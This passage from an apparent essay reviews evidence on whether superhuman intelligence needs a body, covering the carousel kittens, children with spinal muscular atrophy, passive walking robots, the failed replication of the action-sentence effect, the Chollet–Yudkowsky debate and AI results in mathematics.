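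A mind can even learn from records how to experiment. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) reports that artificial agents used data they had no part in producing to learn strategies for intervening, and that explanations in ordinary language helped them apply the strategies to new situations. Language models trained only to predict the next word could do something similar after seeing a few explained examples. These systems learned the strategies without acting, though they had to act to use them.

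Reading about experiments can teach a mind less than choosing them. When Yang and colleagues gave a small model ready-made records of interventions on four-variable problems, its predictions improved to 90% correct, but its account of the causal links got worse. People usually choose an experiment to settle a particular doubt, and that doubt may be missing from the record.

Treating what a model has read as evidence is also risky. *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* (2026) argues that AI agents should help with causal research by inspecting data and explaining methods, but shouldn't supply the causal conclusions, because nobody can tell whether those come from evidence or from associations in text. Roy and Parbhoo's proposal seems open to this objection. They prove that, under certain assumptions about training, common methods can't teach a model to distinguish causal structures that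 produce nearly the same observations. Their remedy is to ask the model what would happen if someone forced one of the variables to take a certain value, without running the experiment, and to have a separate program weigh the answers. One of their examples compares a chain, in which A affects B and B affects C, with a fork, in which B affects both A and C. These can produce identical correlations, so neither a model nor a person who has only the correlations can know what the experiment would show.

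*Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* recommends data, stated assumptions and formal algorithms as the remedy, none of which requires the mind doing the analysis to have a body. The argument from causation shows that somebody has to interfere with the world, but it doesn't show that the mind learning from the result must do so itself. To discover a fact about a new drug or alloy, someone or something has to run a physical experiment, which takes time, but a mind on a server could design the experiment and read the results.

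### The kittens in the carousel

Perhaps the learner's own movement matters instead because the brain needs it to make sense of what the eyes see. The most famous evidence comes from an experiment that the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein published in 1963. They raised kittens in the dark and put them in pairs in a lit carousel for three hours a day. One kitten walked, and its movements pulled the other along in a carrier that kept it from walking, so both saw much the same things.

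Held and Hein then put the kittens on a visual cliff, a platform with a shallow drop on one side and what looks like a deep one on the other. The kittens that had walked could tell the two sides apart, while those that had been carried showed no sign of doing so. Held and Hein concluded that moving by oneself is crucial for developing visual skills.

Later work by Hein and his colleagues gave the result some further support. They covered one of a kitten's eyes while it walked and the other while it rode. The kitten passed the tests with the eye it had used for walking and failed with the other. A general fear of moving or a dull upbringing would have affected both eyes. But they found that passengers could learn a simple visual skill once they were free to walk, although they took longer than kittens that had always been free.

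Other researchers had trouble repeating the original result. In 1988 Richard Walk and his colleagues suggested that the passengers had simply been bored. They raised some kittens that couldn't walk but could watch toy cars racing around a track, and others that could drive a small cart by lifting their heads. Kittens that paid attention to their surroundings learned to judge depth without walking. Held also tested people wearing prisms that shifted everything they saw to one side. His volunteers adjusted when they moved by themselves and mostly didn't when somebody else moved them, but several other laboratories found no such difference. By the late 1970s, researchers generally thought that moving by oneself helps people adjust but isn't essential.

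All of these kittens could at least move their heads and choose where to look, so the experiments don't show what would happen to an animal that could do nothing at all. The experiments also measured how well kittens could use sight to guide their movements, for example when judging a drop. Kittens need this ability to move safely, but it is much narrower than general intelligence, and a mind that didn't move around would not need it.

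### Children who could hardly move

Children with spinal muscular atrophy provide more direct evidence. This genetic disease kills the nerve cells that control the muscles but leaves the senses intact. Without treatment, children with type 1, a severe form that begins in the first months of life, never sit up unaided, and children with type 2 can sit but not walk. If exploring the world with hands and feet were necessary for intelligence, these children should be far behind.

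Zappa, LoMauro and colleagues (2021), in *Intellectual abilities, language comprehension, speech, and motor function in children*, examined the records of 22 untreated children with spinal muscular atrophy type 1, aged 3 to 11, at a clinic in Milan. The children had taken a reasoning test that involved finding the missing piece of a pattern. Most such tests require pointing or speaking, so the examiner pointed to each of the six options in turn, and the child signalled yes or no with a sound or a movement of the eyes or eyebrows. Their median IQ was 120, and nobody scored below 100. IQ had almost no correlation with the ability to move (0.015). Thirteen of the children also took a test of grammar comprehension, and their median score was exactly average for their age.

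The average of 120 is probably too high for children with type 1 as a whole. The clinic had seen 74 of them, but the study left out those who could not reliably signal yes and no, whose health was unstable, or whose records were missing. It also had no comparison group of healthy children. The main result holds despite this selection, because 22 children who had never sat up by themselves could reason at least as well as most children their age.

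Children with type 2 spinal muscular atrophy do well even at tasks about space, where missing out on crawling and walking ought to matter most. *Cognitive performance of children with spinal muscular atrophy* (Polido, Miranda and colleagues, 2019) reviews three small studies by the psychologists James Rivière and Roger Lécuyer. In one, the researchers hid a toy under one of three cups, turned the table around and let the child look for it. Twelve two-year-olds with the disease did as well as healthy children. In another hiding game they did better, possibly because healthy toddlers grab impulsively at the wrong place. They also understood words such as "behind" and "under" as well as other children did.

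Polido and colleagues also describe a less encouraging experiment, in which 12 children with type 1 matched pairs of pictures by looking at them while a camera tracked their eyes. They did as well as healthy children when the pictures were identical, but were slower and less accurate when they had to match an object to its colour, a capital letter to a small one, or a numeral to its name. Some may have struggled with the equipment, and matching letters depends on having learned the alphabet.

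The best evidence for a link between handling things and thinking comes from *Beyond Gross Motor Function* (Biagi, Rinaldi and colleagues, 2026), which studied 32 toddlers with type 1 who had received the drugs or gene therapy now available. Their median cognitive score was 85, compared with an average of 100 for healthy children. Toddlers who were more skilled with their hands tended to have higher cognitive scores (a correlation of 0.65), but strength and whole-body movement had no clear relation to the scores. A defender of embodied cognition might expect this result if toddlers learn mainly by picking things up.

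Biagi and colleagues discuss several other explanations. Some items in the cognitive test involve reaching for or handling objects, so a child with weak hands could lose marks without being any worse at thinking. Hand control and thinking also depend partly on the same areas of the brain, and the disease may harm both. Hand skill was even more closely related to language, at 0.75, than to the cognitive score, which may be significant. These toddlers also had much better control of their bodies than the untreated children in Milan, yet scored lower. The ages and tests were too different for a fair comparison, but this isn't the pattern one would expect if movement were the main thing holding the children back.

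*Cognitive and neurodevelopmental outcomes in spinal muscular atrophy* (Gnazzo, Pisanò and colleagues, 2026) reviews 23 studies and finds that intelligence is largely normal in the milder types and varies widely in type 1. It gives three possible reasons for the difficulties some children have: the missing protein has functions in the brain as well as in the nerves that control muscles, many tests require movement, and the children have fewer chances to explore and to play with others. Only the last would support the claim that a mind must act in the world to learn about it, and existing studies can't separate that reason from the other two.

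These children still learn about the world through their bodies. They see, hear and feel, choose where to look, and can get other people to act for them. Fifteen of the 22 in Milan drove powered wheelchairs, and all but one went to school or kindergarten. They also inherited brains that evolved in ancestors who walked and climbed. They show that a person can become intelligent with very little physical action of their own, provided that they have working senses and people who respond to them. A language model has people who respond to it during part of its training and, if it takes in images, a limited form of sensing.

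### Needing a body only once

Even if a mind needs some physical experience, it might need it only for a while. *The Need For a Body*, a blog post by the writer Kevin Kelly on The Technium, describes the idea that a body could be scaffolding for intelligence. An AI system would learn about cause and effect, or near and far, by moving around in the world. Its makers could then transfer what it had learned to systems that had never had a body.

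Because a neural network is easy to copy, a company could train one in a few hundred robots and then run copies of it without the robots. Each copy would have something like the memory of a body. People can't do this because nobody can copy a trained brain.

Kelly has doubts about this. He suspects that a human mind without a body wouldn't stay sane for long, and he thinks that AI systems with bodies would be more useful to people. The first worry may not apply to a program, which didn't evolve to expect a constant stream of sensations. His second point is about which machines are worth building, and it doesn't rule out very intelligent machines without bodies.

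It may also matter whether a mind learns before or after it gets a body. Duke Institute for Brain Sciences' *Can Intelligence Be Separated From the Body?* mentions the roboticist Boyuan Chen, who doubts the intelligence of robots that learn first and enter the physical world only afterwards. But Figure's humanoid practised its movements in simulation before using them on real hardware, so this order seems to work for at least some physical skills. Chen's doubt also doesn't apply to minds that have a body early and then lose it.

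Copies of a mind that learned in a body could all use its knowledge that unsupported objects fall, but knowing how hard to squeeze with a particular robot hand would be of little use to a copy without that hand. The copies would also stop learning unless their makers arranged otherwise. Fellous and colleagues note that a language model learns during a long and expensive training period, and that its network then stays the same while people use it. A copy could still reason about the world its robot had known, but if it met a new material or a new kind of machine, it would need new experiments, its own or someone else's.

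## Whether the body does part of the thinking

Defenders of the claim about constitution, that the body does part of the thinking, mean quite different things by it. Some roboticists point to bodies whose mechanics seem to take the place of computation. Some psychologists argue that people understand words and actions by using the brain systems that move their own limbs. Some biologists and philosophers hold that thinking grows out of a living thing's need to keep itself alive.

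### Legs that walk by themselves

Some toys can walk down a gentle slope without a motor. Tad McGeer, an aeronautical engineer, built a walking machine on the same principle and worked out why it doesn't fall over. His explanation in *Passive Dynamic Walking* (1990) starts with a rimless wagon wheel rolling on the ends of its spokes. The wheel loses some speed whenever a spoke hits the ground. On a level floor it soon stops, but on a slope gravity makes up the loss. A wheel going too fast loses more speed at each impact than gravity restores, and one going too slowly loses less, so the wheel settles at a steady speed without anything controlling it.

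McGeer's walker does much the same with legs. While one foot is on the ground, the other leg swings forward like a pendulum and arrives in time for the next step. The machine has no motor, sensor or computer. It walked down a 2.5% slope at 0.46 metres a second and could recover from small disturbances. McGeer calculated that 70% of a change in its speed would remain after one step and about 17% after five.

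McGeer took the idea from the Wright brothers, who learned to build good gliders before they added an engine. *Efficient Bipedal Robots Based on Passive-Dynamic Walkers* (Collins, Ruina and colleagues, 2005) presents three robots that add power to this kind of design and walk on level ground. The one from Cornell University has a hip that swings freely and knees with only latches. When one foot lands, a spring extends the other ankle and pushes the robot forward, and a small motor then rewinds the spring. Its control program has 68 lines of code, and the only thing the robot detects about its surroundings is when a foot touches the ground.

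Engineers compare walkers of different sizes by their cost of transport:

cost of transport = energy used ÷ (weight × distance travelled)

The Cornell robot uses 11 joules each second to move a weight of about 127 newtons 0.4 metres, so its cost is 11 ÷ (127 × 0.4), or about 0.2. This is the same as a person's, and far below the estimate for Honda's ASIMO, the best-known humanoid robot of the time:

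| Walker | Cost of transport | How it controls its legs |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.2 | Brain, spinal cord and muscles |
| Cornell robot | 0.2 | On/off signals once per step |
| ASIMO | 3.2 (estimate) | Controls every joint angle at all times |
| MIT learning robot | 10.5 | Adjusts its ankles 200 times a second |

*Powered bipedal robots based on unpowered walking toys* (2004) explains that the figure for ASIMO comes from its weight, battery capacity and walking speed. The comparison makes the Cornell robot look better than it is. That robot can only walk forwards, whereas ASIMO could also turn, sidestep and climb stairs. Even at its best, the Cornell robot started walking in only about 30% of attempts, and on average one part broke per day of testing.

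The MIT robot used the most energy in the table for its weight and the distance it walked, largely because it was light and slow and carried a powerful computer. But its body made it easy to teach. It could already walk down a ramp with its ankles locked, and it learned to walk on a level floor in about ten minutes by adjusting 35 numbers. Earlier attempts to teach two-legged robots had needed far more trials in simulation, or ready-made movements to start from.

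### Whether the legs are computing

Roboticists often call what such bodies contribute "morphological computation". *Evaluating Morphological Computation in Muscle and DC-motor Driven Models of Human Hopping* (Ghazi-Zahedi, Haeufle and colleagues, 2015) defines it as processes in the body or its surroundings that the brain would otherwise have to perform. The roboticists Matej Hoffmann and Rolf Pfeifer also spoke of "intelligence by mechanics" in *The implications of embodiment for behavior and cognition* (2012).

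Hoffmann has since turned against this view. Müller and Hoffmann (2017), in *What Is Morphological Computation?*, examined four typical cases and concluded that the body rarely computes anything. Usually its shape makes control easier, as in the walkers, or perception easier. Hoffmann (2025), in *The body is not there to compute*, gives the example of insects' eyes, whose various shapes suit tasks such as avoiding obstacles. He argues that unless we say everything in nature computes, the passive walker doesn't compute, because nobody designed it to.

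A few bodies do compute. In a method called reservoir computing, researchers feed a signal into a springy or rubbery body as a series of pushes. The body's wobbling depends in a complicated way on the latest push and earlier ones. The researchers measure the wobbling at several points and train a simple program to combine the measurements into an answer. They have done this with soft arms modelled on an octopus's. Hoffmann regards such bodies as demonstrations, not practical technology. *Morphological Cognition* (2025) uses morphological computation alone to classify images of handwritten digits, but ordinary software has been good at this since the 1990s.

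*Intelligence as Computation* (2024) defends the opposite view. The part of a computer chip that does arithmetic also works because of how its materials are arranged, so if the chip computes, it seems arbitrary to deny that a body does. One difference is that engineers arranged the chip so that its states stand for numbers, so it can get a sum wrong, whereas a walker that falls over hasn't miscalculated anything. Some of this disagreement is about how to use the word "compute", and settling it wouldn't tell us much about minds without bodies, because the legs solve the problem of walking on those legs, and a mind on a server doesn't have that problem.

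Brooks's robots, which people sometimes cite as further evidence that the body does part of the thinking, show only that some useful behaviour doesn't need a central model. *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991) describes how they worked unsupervised in ordinary offices, using several independent control processes, each with its own link to sensing and action. Those processes were still computation, not thinking done by the body. In *Intelligence without Robots*, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni replied that a program could deal with a real environment without being a robot, because operating systems and databases are real environments too. Today's AI agents, which work mostly in software, show that he was right.

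### Helping to think and being part of thinking

A body can help solve a problem without being part of the mind. The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa think that many arguments for the claim about constitution overlook this. These arguments start from the fact that thinking is closely coupled to something outside the head, meaning that each continually affects the other, and infer that the outside thing is part of the thinking. Adams and Aizawa mock this inference with a joke in which a pencil thinks that two and two make four because it is coupled to a mathematician. They also point out that the metal strip in a thermostat bends as the room warms up, but nobody thinks the room is bending.

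The same objection applies to the children who do fractions with pieces of a pie. The pieces and the children's thoughts would affect each other just as much if the pieces were only an aid.

The philosopher Andy Clark, one of the objection's main targets, replies that his argument rests on what the outside thing does, and never rested on coupling alone. If a process would count as thinking inside the head, he says, it should also count outside it. His best-known example, from a 1998 paper with Chalmers, is a man with memory loss who looks up addresses in a notebook as other people recall them from memory. Adams and Aizawa answer that notebooks don't work much like human memory, and that the marks in them have meaning only because people gave them meaning.

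Clark's reply seems reasonable, but it doesn't support the view that a body is necessary. If something counts as part of a mind because of the job it does, then anything else that does the same job, including a computer chip, could also count. The reasoning that lets a body be part of a mind therefore makes it harder to show that a mind must have one. To show that a superhuman mind would need a body, someone would have to find a job in thinking that only a body can do.

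### Understanding with the motor system

Understanding other people's words and actions may be one kind of thinking that involves the body. According to this theory, someone who hears "Meghan served Michael the volleyball" partly simulates serving a volleyball, using the same brain systems that would control the serve.

Famous experiments by the psychologists Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak seemed to confirm this in 2002. Participants judged whether sentences made sense, and answered by moving a hand towards or away from their bodies. They were faster when the movement matched the sentence, such as moving towards themselves after "Art handed you the pen". In the first experiment, with 35 people, the effect was 155 milliseconds in an average response time of 1,766 milliseconds.

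Morey, Kaschak and colleagues, including Glenberg, repeated a version of the experiment in 18 laboratories (*A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)*, 2021). They published their methods and standards for success before collecting the data. They had 1,278 participants after excluding left-handers, people who made too many mistakes and some who weren't fluent enough in English.

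The effect was essentially zero, and no laboratory found it reliably. In the 12 laboratories with native English speakers, people who heard a sentence in which someone handed them something, such as a pen, took an average of 1,928 milliseconds to begin moving towards themselves and 1,929 to begin moving away. When the sentence described them handing something to someone else, the times were 1,941 and 1,942.

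Some papers still defend the effect. *Embodied Processing at Six Linguistic Granularity Levels* points out that in almost every laboratory, matching movements sped up one cluster of participants and slowed down another, so the two cancelled out on average. If this is right, language and movement do affect each other. But the theory predicted faster responses, so its defenders would now need to predict who will speed up and who will slow down. *The action-sentence compatibility effect in third person action sentence comprehension* still calls the effect essential evidence for embodied cognition, though it acknowledges that recent findings suggest the effect is unstable.

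Morey and colleagues caution that their result undermines only one kind of evidence. Brain scans also show activity in motor areas when people read about actions. But a scan can't easily show whether this activity helps people understand the words or happens because they have already understood them.

People born without arms provide a more direct test, since they have never made the movements they would simulate if the theory were right. Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2023), in *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions*, tested eight people born without arms or with severely underdeveloped ones. In one experiment, participants watched clips of an actress miming actions such as playing the guitar. The first clip lasted a third of a second, and each later clip showed slightly more, until the viewer could name the action. The eight did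 not need to see more of the action than 27 people with typical arms did.

Another experiment did find a difference. Its film showed only 12 moving dots, which marked the joints of someone performing an action. Seven of the eight people had legs, and they typically recognised 18 of the 20 leg actions but only 10 of the 20 arm actions. The comparison group recognised 17 leg actions and 14 arm actions. The eighth person, who had neither arms nor legs, did worse than the comparison group on both. Yet when the researchers showed the same arm actions in ordinary video, all eight recognised nearly every one.

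Vannuscorps and Caramazza argued from their first five participants, in *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation* (2016), that vision alone could be enough even for the dots. But they now think that people usually recognise actions by sight, and that silently imitating a movement helps when the view is poor. A similar exception appears in a task described in *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*, where people judge whether a pictured hand is a left or a right one and take longer when its position would be awkward for their own hand. Maimon-Mor, Schone and colleagues found in *Motor control drives visual bodily judgements* (2020) that people born with one hand make more errors on this task than people with two.

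There is less evidence that experience of moving helps people understand words. Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2019), in *Conceptual processing of action verbs with and without motor representations*, asked two people with severely shortened or missing arms to judge whether verbs were concrete or abstract. Some verbs named things they had done, such as writing, which one of them does with his feet, and others named things they had never done, such as shovelling. The study detected no advantage for the familiar actions, but with only two participants it could easily have missed a small one. Similarly, *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* reports that some people whose faces have been paralysed since birth recognise expressions as well as anyone.

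Even if the results had favoured the theory, they wouldn't have shown that understanding requires a body, because the motor system that does the simulating is mostly in the brain. If a machine needed something similar, its makers could give it a simulation of arms and hands that would run on the same server as the rest of its software.

### Thinking and staying alive

A living cell continually makes the molecules it consists of, including the membrane that holds them together. The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called this "autopoiesis", or self-production, and argued that living is itself a basic way of knowing one's surroundings. The philosopher and cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo added that an organism must also detect when things are getting worse for it and do something about them. In *Mind in Life* (2007), Evan Thompson gives the example of bacteria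 swimming towards sugar, a molecule that is food only because the bacteria need it. Thompson thinks things first acquire significance through needs like this one.

This is a plausible account of how anything came to matter to anyone. It bears on intelligence only if solving a problem requires caring about the outcome, and chess programs are strong evidence against that. Nothing bad happens to a chess program when it loses, yet it plays far better than people who badly want to win. People with needs of their own invented chess and chose winning as the program's goal, which suggests that machines may get their goals from living things, but this doesn't limit how well machines can pursue those goals. Thompson is also concerned with consciousness, and a machine that could never care about anything might still be superhuman at solving problems.

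In *Descartes' Error* (1994), the neurologist Antonio Damasio describes patients with damage to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes who did well on intelligence tests but made disastrous decisions and showed little emotion. One spent nearly half an hour weighing two possible dates for his next appointment. Damasio's explanation is that bodily feelings, such as a tightening stomach, normally mark some options as bad before we start to reason about them, which leaves only a few to consider.

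However, these patients had lost part of the brain, not the body. Damasio also thinks that the brain can often skip the body and produce an imitation of the feeling. A program can narrow down its options in other ways. Modern chess programs, for example, have learned to estimate how good a position is, and spend most of their time on the moves that look promising. If Damasio is right, an intelligent mind needs something that does the job of gut feelings, but it doesn't need a body to provide it.

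Beaulieu and Kriegman (2023), in *Glamour muscles*, use the argument from life against robots as well as language models. In their view, having a body is not enough to be embodied. Engineers decide what a robot can sense and do, and the robot's activity doesn't change that. If its battery runs out, it works just as well once somebody recharges it. An organism must maintain its own body or die, and living things have evolved ways to sense things their ancestors could not, such as light. Beaulieu and Kriegman see no reason in principle why moving through space should teach a machine more than other kinds of action. They suggest that a program unable to move could, under the right conditions, be more embodied than a walking, talking robot.

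Their most striking example is an experiment by Gordon Pask, a pioneer of cybernetics, who used electric currents to grow metal circuits in a solution. He supplied energy only to the circuits that responded at all to sound. The circuits grew into sound sensors, although nobody had designed the parts for that purpose.

A mind that could develop new senses in this way would have an advantage over one that could sense only what its designers had thought of. But a mind can also gain a new sense by having an instrument built. People have no organ for detecting radio waves. They worked out that such waves should exist, and then built receivers. A program that could reason well and get engineers to build things for it could extend its senses in the same way.

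*What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, July 2026) presents a broader version of the case. Bakshi, who works at an Indian law firm, doesn't think embodiment is the only thing missing. The paper lists 23 requirements for general intelligence, drawn from AI research, anthropology, law and economics. Bakshi argues that progress on one doesn't amount to progress on the others, so simply making models larger can't be enough. On grounding, Bakshi appeals to the idea that people build their concepts from bodily experience, and adds that an agent whose symbols don't connect to the shared world couldn't be a witness or sign a contract.

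A court's reasons for rejecting a witness may have little to do with how well the witness can solve problems. The argument also has difficulty with Bakshi's definition of general intelligence as the capacity to acquire and use skills in any field, given enough time and information. If a system without a body could do this, it would be generally intelligent by that definition, and a body would not be necessary. Bakshi acknowledges that humans are the only example available and tries to keep only the requirements that any general intelligence would have to meet, but it is very hard to identify those from one example.

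### Calculating what a body does mechanically

A machine can often calculate what a body does through its mechanics. McGeer calculated his walker's gait by looking for a stride that ends in the same state in which it began, and a computer could find one in about five rounds of approximation. But first he had to balance each leg on a knife edge to find its centre of mass to within about a millimetre, and time its swings to find out how its mass was distributed. Even then, the walker stepped more slowly than he had first predicted. He suspected friction under its rubber soles but had no way to measure it separately, so he chose a value that made the calculation fit. The walker could walk without any of these numbers because its legs already had the mass and the friction.

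Calculation can also use more energy, as the MIT robot's computer did, although chips have become far more efficient since then. But calculation is much easier to change. A computer can switch to a different way of walking by running different code, whereas the builders of the Cornell robot had to keep making new feet, and only one of the shapes they tried worked. How much the drawbacks of calculation matter depends on what the mind is doing. A mind on a server that only predicts how a walker will move can take as long as it needs, but if it is keeping a robot upright, it has to finish the calculation before the robot falls.

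## Whether depending on a body would put a ceiling on intelligence

Even if intelligence depends on having a body, that alone wouldn't rule out superhuman intelligence. Mathematicians need oxygen, but once they have enough, more of it doesn't help them prove theorems. Astronomers depend on telescopes in a different way, because a bigger mirror shows fainter stars. A telescope limits what an astronomer can see, but building a larger one raises that limit.

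To get from dependence on a body to a ceiling on intelligence, the argument has to run roughly like this:

1. A mind can be only as intelligent as its body allows.
2. No machine could have a body that allows much more intelligence than a human body does.
3. So no machine could be much more intelligent than the best humans.

The usual arguments for embodied cognition support at most the first premise. The second needs its own defence, because engineers seem to have several ways around a body's limits. They could give a machine senses that people lack, such as infrared vision. They could give one mind many bodies, as with the fleet of a hundred drones, and let it learn from all of them at once. They could simulate a body, as Figure did when it trained its humanoid in virtual environments. They could also replace parts of a body with instruments, as people did with radio receivers.

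Someone could still defend the second premise by arguing that new senses and limbs are useless to a mind that didn't develop with them.

### A human brain in an octopus

François Chollet argued something close to this in his 2017 essay "The implausibility of intelligence explosion". An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems design successively better AI systems until machines far surpass humans. Chollet imagined a newly created human brain in the body of an octopus at the bottom of the sea. He doubted that it would learn to use its eight limbs or survive more than a few days, because a human brain has built-in expectations of hands that grab, a mouth that sucks and eyes in a head that turns. He concluded that intelligence can grow only if mind, body and surroundings develop together. He compared improving the brain alone to speeding up a factory's conveyor belt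 and expecting the whole factory to produce more.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) answered the essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He pointed out that a brain can suit a particular body in two quite different ways, and used coin-tossing to illustrate them. Laplace's rule of succession is a way of predicting a coin whose bias you don't know:

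probability of heads = (heads so far + 1) ÷ (tosses so far + 2)

A predictor that always gives heads a probability of 0.73 starts out the same as one that follows Laplace's rule but begins as if it had already seen 72 heads and 26 tails. The second predictor's first prediction is 73 ÷ 100, which is also 0.73. If the coin lands heads only 7% of the time, the fixed predictor never improves, while the other's prediction will typically fall to about 0.13 after a thousand tosses and 0.08 after ten thousand.

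The parts of the brain that control movement might resemble either predictor, and the octopus thought experiment doesn't show which. Yudkowsky doubted that it matters. People learn to drive cars and fly planes, though they didn't evolve to do either, so he expected that they could also learn to steer an octopus-like robot from a console, or write software to do it. Even if a machine needed three days to get used to a new body, the delay would be short. Chollet may well be right that every mind needs some experience with its body, but we still wouldn't know how much it needs.

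Chollet also mentioned children who grew up in the wild without other people and, he said, never developed human intelligence. Whether or not these stories are reliable, the children in them had ordinary human bodies but no human company. The children with spinal muscular atrophy in Milan could move very little, but they had families and schools, and they reasoned well. If anything, the comparison suggests that a developing mind needs other people more than it needs physical movement.

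Chollet's remaining evidence was that people with extraordinary IQs don't go on to control the world, which he took to show that their surroundings limit them more than their brains do. Yudkowsky replied that all human brains have nearly the same size and design, so the differences between people tell us little about what a very different mind could do. He also asked why the same reasoning wouldn't prove that humans can't be much more capable than chimpanzees. This seems a good question for anyone who thinks the body sets the limit, because chimpanzees have hands, forward-facing eyes and much the same senses as we do, yet they have never come close to building a rocket. Chollet could answer that culture made the difference, and no doubt a person raised alone in a forest wouldn't build one either. But then the limit comes from culture and tools, and a machine can read what a culture has written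 down and use many of its tools.

Yudkowsky's own positive evidence was thinner. It came mostly from AlphaGo Zero, a program that started with no human games and, after three days of playing against itself, was far better at Go than any person. He saw no strong reason why a machine couldn't overtake human reasoning in general the same way. One reason for doubt is that the rules of Go are complete, so a computer can simulate millions of games with no errors in the results. Nobody has a complete set of rules for how a living cell or even a kitchen works. In 2017 it was a guess that anything much broader than board games would turn out like Go.

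### Trade-offs in brains and machines

Kevin Kelly, who wrote about the body as possible scaffolding for intelligence, also argues in *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017) that superhuman AI is a myth. He says that people think with their whole bodies, including the nervous system in the gut, so a mind running on silicon would think differently. In his view, intelligence has many dimensions, and no mind can be best on all of them. A squirrel can remember where it buried several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is less intelligent in other ways. Kelly argues that machines will have to make trade-offs too, so specialists will outperform a mind that tries to do everything. He also asks how we know that humans aren't already at the maximum.

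If Kelly is right about all of this except the last suggestion, machines can still have superhuman intelligence in a specified field. Kelly himself expects them to exceed us on many dimensions and thinks their strangeness will be their main advantage, but he denies that a single mind could beat people at everything they do. He may be right, but that limit is much weaker than the word "myth" suggests, because many specialised programs could work together, and whether they were a group or a single mind might not matter much to the people dealing with them.

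Kaura's blog post *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* discusses the trade-offs that limit human brains, many of which are biological. A bigger head would still have to fit through the birth canal. Nerve cells would begin to fire at random if they were much smaller, and the signals between them are slow. Brains also use a lot of energy. According to Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, the human brain makes up 2% of the body's weight but uses 20% of its resting energy, and communication accounts for four-fifths of the cortex's energy use.

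In these examples, the body limits human intelligence. A data centre isn't constrained by birth or the need to find food. Its needs for electricity and cooling are large and impose other limits, but there is no particular reason why those should fall at the human level.

Kaura adds that people who are good at one kind of thinking tend to be good at others, which would be odd if every gain in one ability meant a loss in another. This is some evidence against such trade-offs, but it doesn't rule out ones that appear only at levels no human has reached. Kaura admits that nobody knows where the limits for machines are. A reader commenting on the post raised two limits that apply to every mind. Sorting a list of N items by comparing them takes on the order of N log N steps, and a fixed set of noisy data contains only so much information. A body wouldn't change the first limit, but it could help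 with the second by collecting more data, as could any other measuring device.

### Programs and what runs them

Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, argues, more radically, that it is a mistake to attribute intelligence to a program without specifying what runs it and where, because software is only a configuration of hardware. Bennett thinks AI instead treats software as a mind and hardware as its body, much as René Descartes thought that an immaterial mind acted on the body through a gland in the brain. Bennett calls this view computational dualism.

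Which function a logic gate computes depends on how we interpret its voltages, and nothing inside the gate settles which interpretation is right. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) uses a gate as an example to argue that computation can't by itself produce consciousness, but the example is useful without that conclusion. Suppose a gate has two inputs and puts out 5 volts only when both inputs are at 5 volts. If 5 volts stands for "true" and 0 volts for "false", the gate computes "and". If we swap the meanings, the same gate computes "or", because its output is now "true" whenever at least one input is.

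Bennett's main example is AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that weighs up every computable explanation of what it has observed and favours the simplest. Its inventor's colleagues and followers once thought that it marked the upper limit of intelligence. But how simple an explanation is depends partly on the language in which it is written. If f₁ is a program, f₂ the interpreter that turns it into behaviour and f₃ the world in which it pursues its goals, then its success is:

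f₃(f₂(f₁))

So a claim about f₁ alone has no definite meaning. This matters little for an agent that only predicts, because changing the interpreter changes the number of mistakes by no more than a constant. It can matter more for an agent that acts, because such an agent sees only the results of what it has tried. With some interpreters, it might start out convinced that a useful action would be disastrous, so never try it and never find out otherwise. As Bennett explains, Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter showed in 2015 that this problem undermines the existing proofs that AIXI is optimal.

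Bennett replaces dualism with a view of the mind as part of its environment, and derives an upper limit on its intelligence. A physical system can register only certain facts about the world, which make up its "vocabulary". It learns by finding a rule that fits the examples it has seen. If all tasks are equally likely, the rule most likely to work on new ones is the "weakest", the one that covers the most cases. A robot that has watched people lift red cups by the handle would do better to learn a rule for all cups than one for red cups. The most intelligent system possible would have the weakest correct rule and a vocabulary that allowed rules as weak as possible. A vocabulary containing every fact would always be sufficient, but nobody can build a system with one, and even a very large vocabulary could make learning impractical. Bennett therefore expects artificial general intelligence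 to be safer and more limited than people have supposed.

The theories Bennett has in mind are about agents like AIXI, which no real computer could run. A machine could fall far short of AIXI and still be far more intelligent than any human. People have finite vocabularies too, and Bennett's proof doesn't show that ours is close to the best. A new sensor could raise a machine's limit if it added the right facts to the vocabulary, which is the opposite of what the second premise requires. Rejecting dualism doesn't commit anyone to a low ceiling either. *Intelligence as Computation* also objects to the division between brain and body, but it treats intelligence as computation and holds that digital, analog and quantum computers all have the same power in principle.

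Bennett's warning applies to claims about programs in the abstract. It doesn't rule out testing what a particular model can do on the machines that run it.

### Three results in mathematics

A machine without a body has the best chance of overtaking people in mathematics, and by the end of 2026 there was much more evidence to consider than AlphaGo Zero. A mathematician had worked with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis, and OpenAI's models had produced three other major results.

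The first came in May, when an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points at the corners of a square give four such pairs, and squashing the square until one diagonal is also one unit long gives five. He conjectured that for large numbers of points, the maximum number of pairs grows only barely faster than the number of points. MIRI's *The Erdős Proof and AI Capabilities* (2026) describes how the model disproved this on its own. Prominent mathematicians verified the proof, and one of them called the problem "arguably the best known problem in Discrete Geometry". According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, the model was general-purpose and OpenAI had not trained it specifically for mathematics. The problem is about distances in space,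 so if seeing and moving helped with any part of mathematics, one would expect them to help here.

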